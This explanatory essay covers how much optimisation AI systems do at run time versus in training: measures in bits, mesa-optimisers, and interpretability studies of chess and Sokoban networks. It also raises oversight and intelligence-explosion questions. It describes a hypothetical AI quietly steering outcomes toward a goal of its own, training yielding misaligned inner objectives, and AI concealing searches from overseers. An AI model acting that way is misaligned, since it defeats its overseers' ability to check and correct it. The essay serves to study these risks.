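# How much optimisation a highly capable AI does for itself, and what that means for oversight and an intelligence explosion

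## What the question is about

An AI system's abilities come partly from training, the long automatic procedure by which a developer shapes the system before anyone uses it. They also come from what the system does when given a task, such as trying several answers, comparing and testing them, and keeping the best. Both are optimisation, meaning a process that steers towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. How much of the optimisation the system does itself affects how well people can check its work, and how quickly AI could advance if AI systems did much of the research.

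A warehouse's computer takes six hours every night to match the day's orders to its stock. An engineer gives the program to an AI and asks for a faster version. The AI may recall a known trick, which is to index the stock so that the program can look up each item instead of comparing every order with every shelf. It may reason its way to the same idea by working out where the program spends its time and which steps it repeats. Or it may write ten thousand variants, run them all, discard those that produce wrong matches and keep the fastest. The engineer could get back an identical file in all three cases, but the work behind it would have been done at different times. Programmers found the index trick decades ago and training merely stored it in the AI, whereas the ten thousand trials took place between the engineer's request and the AI's reply.

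Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of its own AI development the company now hands to its Claude language models, describes a real version of this exercise. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. It warns against relying on the absolute figure, which depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and prefers to compare models with each other and with the human. Even that comparison doesn't identify the source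 of the gain, because a stronger model may know better tricks, reason better about the code, choose its trials better or run more of them, and the speedup figure combines all of these effects.

### Training, run time and oversight

A language model is a neural network: a very large number of simple calculating units, arranged in layers, each layer passing numbers on to the next. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and whatever the model has learned lies in its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, describes training as the adjustment of these weights when the network makes mistakes. The standard method is gradient descent. A training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples as a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase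 would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L(θ) for the list of slopes (how steeply the loss changes with each weight) and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training program, not the model, does all of this optimisation, towards a standard that the developer chose.

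Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, complicates this a little because the model produces answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to the good ones. For instance, trainers could reward a model each time its rewrite of a slow program passes the tests and runs faster. The model supplies the candidate rewrites, but the trainers' procedure still selects among them, and the result of that selection still ends up in the weights.

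Run time, also called inference, is when the trained system is working on a task. The basic unit of work is the forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each forward pass produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence. To write a sentence, the system adds each new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A model that writes more before it answers therefore calculates more, and it can build on intermediate results it has written down. The text it writes before it answers is called its chain of thought.

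The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real outputs, of two AI systems answering a riddle. The riddle asks what is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then defended each clue, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system first tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. The reasoning system was doing a very small search, which is optimisation that works by generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. This was visible search, because it took place in written text that anyone could follow. A network might also do hidden search, comparing candidates inside its own activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and leaving no readable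 record.

Tools let a system do more at run time. Developers surround a model with software that lets it run code, browse the web and keep notes, and they call the result an agent. Without tools, an AI working on the warehouse program can only estimate which of two variants is faster, but with them it can run both and time them. The timing test is then the grader, meaning whatever scores the candidates. Longer chains of thought, more attempts and more tool calls all use more compute, meaning computing work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from extra compute at the time of use and from the later stages of training, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs.

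Training and run-time search each affect the other. Developers use additional training to teach models to reason well at run time, so a model's skill at searching comes partly from training. Search results also end up in model weights through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a more powerful one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. A trick that one system finds in ten thousand timed trials may therefore be available to its successor without any search. How much optimisation an AI did depends on the particular system and occasion, and you can't tell from its output alone.

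Oversight means checking all this. The overseer is the person or system that judges an AI's outputs and decides what to reward or allow. It could be the warehouse's engineer reading the new program before she installs it, a set of automatic tests, or a second AI. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they go in, and the company says that human code review has become a bottleneck. What an overseer can check depends on which of the three ways the AI used to speed up the warehouse program. If it used a known trick, the engineer can check it against a textbook. If it reasoned in a chain of thought, she can read that, which helps to the extent that the text reflects what actually produced the answer. If it ran ten thousand trials, she has a log and the fastest version, and possibly nobody, including the AI, can explain why that version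 is fastest beyond pointing to the timings.

### By the system, of the system, for the system

Saying that an AI optimises "on its own behalf" can mean three things, and people often switch between them when arguing about advanced AI. In optimisation *by* the system, the system does work that its trainers do not. Optimisation *of* the system improves the system itself. Optimisation *for* the system serves the system's own goals rather than those of its user or developer. Each can occur without the other two.

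The ten thousand warehouse variants are only optimisation by the system. The AI searches for a better stock program, the warehouse benefits, and the AI needs no stake in the result. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a model of roughly this kind, a text predictor with better intuition than any human and no wants. It answers as well as it can because training made it do so, and it has no side-goal of becoming better at answering. A model that fits this description could still run an enormous search when someone asks for a fast program.

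If the slow program is instead the software that delivers the AI's own answers to customers, and a human engineer rewrites it by hand, the AI becomes faster without having done anything. This is optimisation of the system but not by it, and ordinary training is the same thing on a vast scale.

The remaining case has to be hypothetical. Suppose training has unintentionally left the AI inclined to spread one particular software library as widely as possible. Given the warehouse program, it recalls the index trick and offers the version that requires that library. It has done almost no search and is no more capable than before, yet it has steered the outcome towards a goal of its own. Existing models may or may not have goals in a strong enough sense for this, but the example requires only that recalled answers could serve such a goal just as well as answers that take much more computation.

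Some projects already use an AI to optimise AI. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a coding agent from Google's AI laboratory that combines a language model with evolutionary search: the model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the agent had found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used heavily by Gemini, the family of models on which AlphaEvolve runs. This made the multiplication 23% faster but cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, so a large gain in one component can be a small gain in the whole. Tuning of this sort had taken experts weeks, while the agent's automated experiments took days. The agent sped up the training of the models it runs on, but it did so for Google's purposes, on a problem that Google had set.

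Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, counts an AI as having improved itself, in a practical sense, if it rewrites its own code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money for more server time, because each adds to the stock of problem-solving ability. He also gives an argument that connects the three senses of optimisation "for itself" (by the system, on the system and for the system's own goals). An agent with almost any goal will reach it more fully if it is better at solving problems, so an AI with goals of its own would have a reason to improve itself. But he recommends keeping that argument separate from the question of how fast an AI could improve if it tried. The same caution applies more widely, since evidence that an AI runs large searches does not show that it has goals of its own or is making itself more capable. The question of how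 much optimisation a capable AI does for itself is primarily about optimisation by the system. What the search is for matters when the AI is searching for a better AI, and the system's goals matter when asking why it might enlarge or conceal a search.

### The intelligence explosion and three questions

The best-known argument about AI systems that improve AI systems comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, finds the idea in Good's writing as early as 1959, before it had a name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines,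 and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky's quotation of the passage omits that condition. "Unquestionably" is doubtful, because the argument doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be or how much harder the next improvement would be to find. Those two quantities determine whether there is ever a crossover, a point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that AI development is "not there yet".

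Good's machine and the warehouse program raise the same three questions. How much of what a capable AI achieves comes from searching, comparing and testing that it does itself at run time, some of it perhaps hidden inside the network, and how much comes from training? Does the AI run large searches only when asked, or would a more capable one choose to run them because ten thousand trials are a good way to get nearly anything done? What happens to oversight when the engineer receives a program that works and passes all her tests, but came from a search too long for her to read?

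## What counts as optimisation and how its amount is measured

Asking how much of the optimisation an AI does itself assumes that optimisation comes in amounts. The usual way of putting a number on it comes from two blog posts of 2008, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by the standard that the process serves, find the outcome it actually reached, and work out what share of the possibilities are at least as good. A smaller share means a smaller target. Taking a logarithm turns the share into a number of bits:

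optimisation in bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Each extra bit of optimisation halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good, and a one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others by chance, we add up the probabilities of the outcomes that are at least as good instead of counting them.

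### The best of 1,024 candidates

Suppose the AI working on the warehouse program writes 1,024 variants independently, times them all and keeps the fastest. On average, about 1 in 1,025 of the variants it could have written would be at least as fast as the winner, so the search achieves about 10 bits of optimisation. (Converting each search's result to bits before averaging gives 10.8, because a few lucky searches score far above the rest.) Doubling the number of variants adds only one bit, so going from 9 bits to 10 takes 512 extra variants, and going from 19 to 20 takes more than half a million.

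Machine-learning researchers call this procedure best-of-n sampling, and they usually measure something else about it: how far it moves the model's output distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer. Their yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, divide its probability under best-of-n by its probability in a single draw and take the logarithm, then average over the answers that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The standard formula is

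KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,024 this gives 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits, which is 1.4 bits less than the first measure.

The gap comes from winners that fall short of the very top. An answer's rank *u* is the share of single draws that it beats. An answer of rank *u* wins only if the other n − 1 draws all rank below it, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw does. Only the best possible answer becomes 1,024 times as likely. The logarithm of the factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n over the winners, which gives the formula. In about 37% of runs, none of the 1,024 variants comes from the top 1/1,024 of the distribution. A procedure that always drew evenly from that top slice would move the distribution by exactly 10 bits.

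Neither figure measures effort. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Its counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a grader that prefers 1. After a few draws the winner is almost certainly 1, and no number of draws can move the distribution by more than one bit, although the formula grows without limit. At 1,024 draws the formula gives 8.6 bits, while the true figure is 1. The formula is nearly right when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the paper's bound puts the error for 1,024 draws at about 0.002 nats or less. Long programs may well meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers cannot.

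The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists limits for several other ways of measuring the distance between the two distributions. If one averages over single draws instead of winners, the limit becomes n − 1 − ln n, or 1,016 nats for the same 1,024 variants. Saying that a search "applied so many bits" therefore means almost nothing unless one also says which quantity was calculated.

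### Baselines, resources and value

All these figures depend on a baseline, the range of things that might have happened without the optimisation. If the baseline is random strings of characters, any warehouse program that runs at all scores an enormous number of bits, very few of which reflect its speed. If it is instead the programs that the AI would write in a single attempt, the fastest of 1,024 such programs scores 10 bits. This second baseline is the useful one for separating optimisation at run time from optimisation in training, because it leaves out whatever training had already put into the single attempt. But it also leaves out any search within the attempt, whether in a chain of thought or inside the network.

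The baseline is harder to find outside such simple cases. In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several proposed measures, one commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Getting a taco is also easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a score can reflect the surroundings more than the agent. Weighting each outcome by how likely it would be without the agent corrects for the surroundings, but the commenter replied that working out those likelihoods is nearly the whole problem.

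Another commenter objected that the score depends on the observer's knowledge, so someone who understood a system completely would never be surprised by its results and would never find an optimiser. Alex Altair, who has been working on his own account of optimisation, replied that the baseline is what one would expect if *no* optimiser were present, so understanding the optimiser doesn't lower its score. He added that the bits measure optimisation without defining it, as length measures an object without defining it. This seems right, but it doesn't supply the missing baseline.

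The measure also ignores the resources an optimiser uses. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts the time or the number of trials, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. *Optimization* had already proposed dividing the bits by the resources used and keeping the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation. The dispute resumed in the comments on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). Defenders of the measure argued that time limits enter it indirectly, because an AI that is still working through the possibilities when its deadline passes has achieved nothing and scores zero. The critic answered that the same exhaustive search would then get different scores with ten minutes and with ten years. That is true, but the defenders held that a score belongs to a particular system with its code, hardware and power supply, not to an algorithm in the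 abstract. Their answer works for comparing one AI's results under two time limits, but it doesn't help compare the difficulty of two tasks. Another comment compared subtraction with the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and solving either then earns the same bits, even though subtraction is trivial and nobody knows an efficient general method for the formulas.

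Armstrong's own complaint was that bits measure a solution's rarity rather than its quality. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. Several readers replied that this gap between rarity and quality is a property of the problem being solved. If half of all solutions achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits can add at most 1%. The reply is correct, so we can't judge the practical importance of a search from its bits alone.

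*Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines two ways to account for the value of outcomes. The first replaces the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the share of expected value that those outcomes contribute by default. Value is counted from the worst outcome listed, so adding a worse one changes the score even if it has no chance of happening. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, reaching the best scores 0.93 bits. Adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000, with zero probability, raises that score to 1.58 bits. The second approach, which builds on work by John Wentworth, converts values into probabilities so that pursuing more value becomes equivalent to making outcomes easier to describe in a particular code. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected value. But the scale of value is arbitrary,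 and switching from pounds to pence would multiply the bits by 100. The post ends without a measure that its authors find satisfactory.

### Looking inside the system

Another tradition defines optimisation by the algorithm a system runs rather than by its results. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Two systems can therefore behave identically even though only one is an optimiser. If a trained model, such as a neural network, meets the definition, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser. Whether ordinary training produces mesa-optimisers is a separate, empirical question.

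The two approaches come apart on simple cases:

| System | Bits, judged by results | Internal search for a stored objective? | Where the search happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Many, compared with random bits of plastic | No | In the designer's work |
| Lookup table of perfect chess moves | As many as the game allows | No | In the calculation that filled the table |
| Thermostat | A few at each reading | No, although it stores a target | In the engineer's work |
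| Chess engine | Many | Yes | During each game, and earlier in its programmers' work |

Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but only because a person looked for a shape that would. The 2008 posts exclude the bottle cap for a different reason. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, talk of optimisation is worthwhile only when one can predict the end result better than the steps towards it, and a bottle cap has no steps that are hard to predict. Under this condition, whether something counts as optimisation depends on the observer. An opponent can predict only that the perfect chess table will not lose, whereas somebody with a copy of the table can look up every move.

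The lookup table is the hardest case for a measure based on results. Suppose that in a typical position one legal move in 32 is as good as the one the engine plays. Each choice then counts as 5 bits of optimisation, and a game of 40 moves counts as 200. A table that makes the same moves also scores 200 bits, because the measure depends only on the moves. Under the structural definition, the table does no optimising, and Hubinger and colleagues state that a model which learns the right output separately for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser.

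Comparing a system with its absence can also miss real optimisers. Filan gives examples in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, adapting thought experiments about moral responsibility in which a person could not have acted otherwise. A chess version would be an engine with an equally strong backup ready to take over if it fails. Removing the first engine would hardly change the result of the game, so by this comparison it does almost no optimisation, even though it searches thousands of positions before every move.

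The structural definition has weaknesses too. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer, because the term has no general and precise definition and people can read so little of a network's workings. A programmer can point to the line in a chess engine that scores a position, but in a trained network whatever does that job might be spread over millions of weights. It is unclear how spread out it could be and still count as "explicitly represented".

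### Selection and control

Measured by results, the thermostat does 3 bits of optimisation if it keeps the room within half a degree of the target and the room would otherwise be in that range an eighth of the time. It also stores its target, and fails the structural test only because it applies a fixed rule instead of trying out alternatives. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that excluding such systems isn't obviously right, and that "optimisation" covers two different things.

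Selection means trying out options, getting feedback on each and keeping one. Only the final choice matters, so a bad candidate wastes only the time spent on it. Control means steering along a single path where every action counts and none can be undone. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. *Control vs Selection*, a later post, describes a selection process for the same job, in which a device can teleport you to any point in space and back until you find the target. Best-of-n sampling is selection. The warehouse AI is selecting if it times its variants on a copy of the night's orders, and controlling if it adjusts the live program while the orders come in.

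The distinction explains much of the trouble with baselines. In selection, one can count the alternatives and compare the winner with a random candidate. A missile flies only one path, so any statement about how small its target was depends on imagining the paths it did not fly. The measure in bits is therefore fairly well founded for sampled answers and tested programs, but much less so for an agent acting in the world.

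A chess engine does both selection and control. It can't take back a move, but it chooses each one by examining many that it will never play. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a very powerful controller. We should measure how well the engine selects according to its own model of the game separately from how well it does in the real game. If the model is wrong, a search can do very well by the model and still play poorly. Demski doesn't claim a sharp boundary between selection and control, and suggests that the terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. Still, a controller without any inner search could steer events powerfully, and an overseer who looked only for a list of rejected candidates would miss it.

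### Direct and amortised optimisation

The perfect chess table and the chess engine differ in *when* the work gets done. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, takes a pair of terms for this from statistics. Direct optimisation works out an answer to the problem at hand when the problem arrives. Amortised optimisation pays in advance, by learning a mapping from problems to solutions and then simply applying it. In symbols, with *x* for a problem, *y* for an answer and f_θ for a network with weights θ:

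direct: for each new x, find the y that maximises score(x, y)

amortised: once, find the θ that minimises Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) over many solved examples; then answer each new x with f_θ(x)

The term "amortised" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a large cost over many uses. If training takes as much compute as a million direct searches, and applying the result takes almost none, then training uses less compute in total than direct search after about a million problems.

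The two methods can reach different answers even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimiser would find the best answer to the problem, while an amortised one would find the best estimate its examples support, which will miss the best answer if the examples contain nothing like it. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power to become arbitrarily good, whereas a purely amortised player would have to see millions of games. Millidge concludes that amortised systems should stay closer to their past behaviour and so be easier to predict, while a direct optimiser can depart from it without limit given more time. The argument is plausible for systems that use only one method, but most strong systems use both. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, uses a learned sense of good moves to start its search and a learned estimate of who is winning to cut the search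 short. People also combine the two methods, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when something new matters enough.

Language models similarly combine amortised and direct optimisation. A single forward pass looks amortised, because the model applies a learned mapping once. In 2022 Millidge described prompting a model to write out its reasoning as a way to draw out "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". In these terms, a mesa-optimiser is a direct optimiser that has formed inside what appears to be an amortised one.

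Hubinger and colleagues argue that guaranteeing a given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits of optimisation, which can come from training as it tunes the model or from the trained model as it searches. A high score is therefore evidence that optimisation happened, but the output alone can't show whether it happened during training or when the model ran.

The warehouse's engineer couldn't find this out from the finished program alone. A log of the run would show her the visible trials. She could also vary the time allowed, since a lookup table gives the same chess move however long it has, while an engine with ten times as long can look further ahead. Neither check would reveal a search inside a single forward pass, which takes the same number of steps whether the network is searching or recalling. Someone would have to examine the network itself to detect that kind of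 search.

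## Whether trained networks learn to search internally

Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers a network's loss. If comparing alternatives internally lowers the loss more than storing ready-made answers does, training may produce a network that compares alternatives, even though nobody designed it to. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues set out the conditions under which they expected such a network, or mesa-optimiser, to form. Their argument was theoretical because they thought mesa-optimisers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since looked inside networks that play chess, push boxes around a grid and write rhymes, and have found some of the parts that a search would need.

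### Why training might produce a search

One argument concerns generalisation. Optimisation done in training has to cover every situation the model will meet, whereas a run-time search goes entirely into the situation at hand. Suppose an AI must speed up programs for N warehouses, and each program needs a completely different fix. Training supplies P bits of optimisation and spends f(x) of them on building a model that can apply x bits of its own to each program. Each warehouse then gets

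(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the best training outcome is the x that makes this sum largest. Hubinger and colleagues leave f open. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 warehouses the best x is 5, and the model's own search supplies only 0.5% of the total. With 100 warehouses the best x is 50, which is 40% of the total. From 200 warehouses upwards, it pays to spend the whole training budget on the ability to search.

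The formula assumes that nothing learned in one warehouse helps in another, which is seldom true of real tasks. The index trick would also speed up many slow programs. The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The model supports the claim that more variety tends to favour more search, but it gives no estimate of how much variety is enough.

The second argument is about compression. A network trained on a single very long maze could store every turn, or it could store a general procedure for solving mazes, which takes much less space if the maze is long enough. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, so they might find the general procedure even though a single maze doesn't require it. The same reasoning applies to chess, which has an astronomical number of positions, because one short procedure, looking ahead with the help of rules of thumb, works in all of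 them.

Limits on run-time computation, by contrast, discourage internal search. If training penalises slow answers, a network does better to use rules of thumb worked out during training than to search each time it runs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected a penalty on the length of a program to favour mesa-optimisers and a penalty on its running time to disfavour them. Memory makes search easier, because a network that can store intermediate results and return to them can calculate for longer. Gradient descent may also struggle to build a search procedure, because it needs nearly every step to bring some improvement, and half a search procedure may be no better than none.

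They also thought that a network might learn to search by learning to predict people. People often pursue goals, so a network that predicts them well may need a way to work out how to reach a goal, and it could use the same method to choose its own outputs. Language models learn from human writing, so if this argument applies to any network, it would apply to them.

Any objective inside a mesa-optimiser would come from training too, and it could differ from the one the trainers used. Suppose trainers reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" would earn the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective would search competently for a way to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of preventing this mismatch the inner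 alignment problem. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

### The case against, and what "search" means

According to the compression argument, training is most likely to produce the shortest program. A 2022 post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, disputes this because short programs can be hopelessly slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is perhaps the shortest sorting program. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, but gradient descent adjusts a calculation of fixed size. The post puts this at perhaps 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Every candidate that such a network evaluates in a search uses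 computation that could have gone into better heuristics. The post therefore argues that training is more likely to produce something like a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

A commenter replied that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to land on them. The author answered that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm, a mathematical measure of size, and that such functions need not have short descriptions. The compression argument depends on which kind of simplicity matters in large networks, and neither of them settled that question.

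The post also concedes that its argument doesn't rule out control, in which a system steers without trying out alternatives, and that training may produce search where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. It explains why evolution is a doubtful precedent. A genome is far too small to specify a brain connection by connection, so evolution was under pressure to find compact procedures, while modern networks have weights to spare. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed the same difference.

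John Wentworth, a researcher who had argued that training would favour search, replied with two more reasons to expect it. First, a general search need not be slow, because some shortcuts work on a very wide range of problems. One is to solve an easier version of the problem first to see which options look promising. Second, search is recursive. The same procedure can plan a long journey and each of its stages, which makes it a good use of limited space in a network.

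By this point the two sides meant different things by "search". The post's author meant a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best, and considered human problem-solving "not very search-like" because a person may weigh only a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth meant any process that can take in a problem from a broad class and return a good solution, however few candidates it examines. He regarded enumerating actions and evaluating their consequences as brute force, one wildly inefficient method among many. Another post, *Searching for Search* (2022), concedes that researchers don't really know what "search" is once they look beyond the standard examples.

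Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the two meanings of "search". A network can do only a fixed amount of computation in one pass, which is a good reason to doubt that it works through thousands of candidates. This limit is a much weaker reason to doubt that the network contains an efficient, general way of solving problems, which is all the arguments about mesa-optimisers require.

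Researchers use "planning" for several things, so the experiments need a similar distinction. A network shows look-ahead if it represents a later step and its present output depends on that representation. It has a stored plan if it keeps a future step or goal in its activations and acts to reach it. It compares alternatives if it develops several options and keeps the one that scores best, and only this is search in the strict sense.

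### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network trained to play chess well without a programmed search would have to learn something like one. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, offers a way to test this. It normally combines a neural network with a tree search, a program that explores continuations, but the network can also pick a move by itself in a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used puzzles that the network solves, that have one clearly best line of play, and that are hard to judge without considering later moves.

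Their first experiment made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. This controlled for simple heuristics, which the weaker network would share. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time, and measured how far the odds of the correct move fell. Copying the squares where pieces would land later in the winning line had an unusually large effect. In the second experiment, they cut a single connection that carries information from the landing square of the third move (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) back to the landing square of the first. This also reduced the odds of the correct move by an unusual amount.

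The third experiment used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) repeated the analysis and found that the probes identified the third move with up to 90% accuracy on solved puzzles. Probes show only that the information is present, but the first two experiments show that the network uses it. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that the network looks ahead along the winning line, but they don't show that it follows several lines and chooses between the positions at the end.

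Sandmann and colleagues then asked whether the look-ahead decides the move. They switched off the contributions of later layers to see which move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer but no longer did at the output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", keeping only those in which the network would play the rest of the winning line correctly if given the first move. The look-ahead was still present in these puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and in 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the one connection had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 in the same attention head (a part of the network that moves information between squares).

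Most of the forgotten solutions were aggressive. In 87.3% of them the player gives up material, and in 68.3% the network preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues used measures such as king safety, taken from another chess program, and found that the late layers shift towards safer play. To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, they pushed the activations at one late layer in the direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. They tried steering with four safety measures, and three did much better than the average of 50 random directions.

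They also checked whether the network was only doing what it was trained to do. Leela's network learns to predict which moves the tree search will explore most. On the forgotten puzzles, that search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the correct move.

The effect of steering is less specific than the headline figure suggests. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had ever solved, so some of its effect must come from making the network play more aggressively, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices. It gained 519 puzzles but lost 129 that the network had solved before. The final layer's changes also usually improve play. In a tournament between layers, the full network scored 2,268 on the Elo scale of playing strength, while the layer before the final one scored only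 1,670. Still, the experiments show that a network can look ahead correctly and then play a different move, so finding a planning mechanism isn't enough to predict what a system will do.

### A network that compares routes

The best evidence for search in the strict sense comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network on it by reinforcement learning, without giving it the rules or a planning program. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over from one move to the next. Showing it the opening position ten times before letting it act raised its solve rate by 4.7%, so it evidently benefits from extra time.

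In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes that predicted the network's future box moves from its activations, and found that changing the activations could change the moves. They suggested that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights.

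The network stores its plan in 59 "path channels", each of which is a map of the board. Most of them stand for one direction of movement. A high value on a square of a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops as follows:

1. The network detects the boxes, the targets and the player, and marks a few likely moves next to them.
2. Fixed patterns of weights extend each marked path by a square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Other patterns turn a path into a new direction. These are weaker, so paths tend to continue straight on.
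3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop a path from running through them.
4. If a path runs into an obstacle, the negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps. Another path can then take its place.
5. Where two paths would send the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher value survives.

Separate long-term channels store moves for later. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, these channels hold the second box's move until the first box has passed.

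Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Wiping the path channels' memory of earlier moments reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the team also wiped a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. By rewriting the movement channels, the researchers made the network take a different action of their choosing in 88.1% of 10,000 cases. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes appeared in the channels at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the team removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Making the extension patterns 1.4 times as strong let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

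The network builds alternative routes, discards blocked ones and selects among the rest, which goes beyond looking ahead and storing a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. I think that describes the mechanism fairly, though I have a reservation about the scoring.

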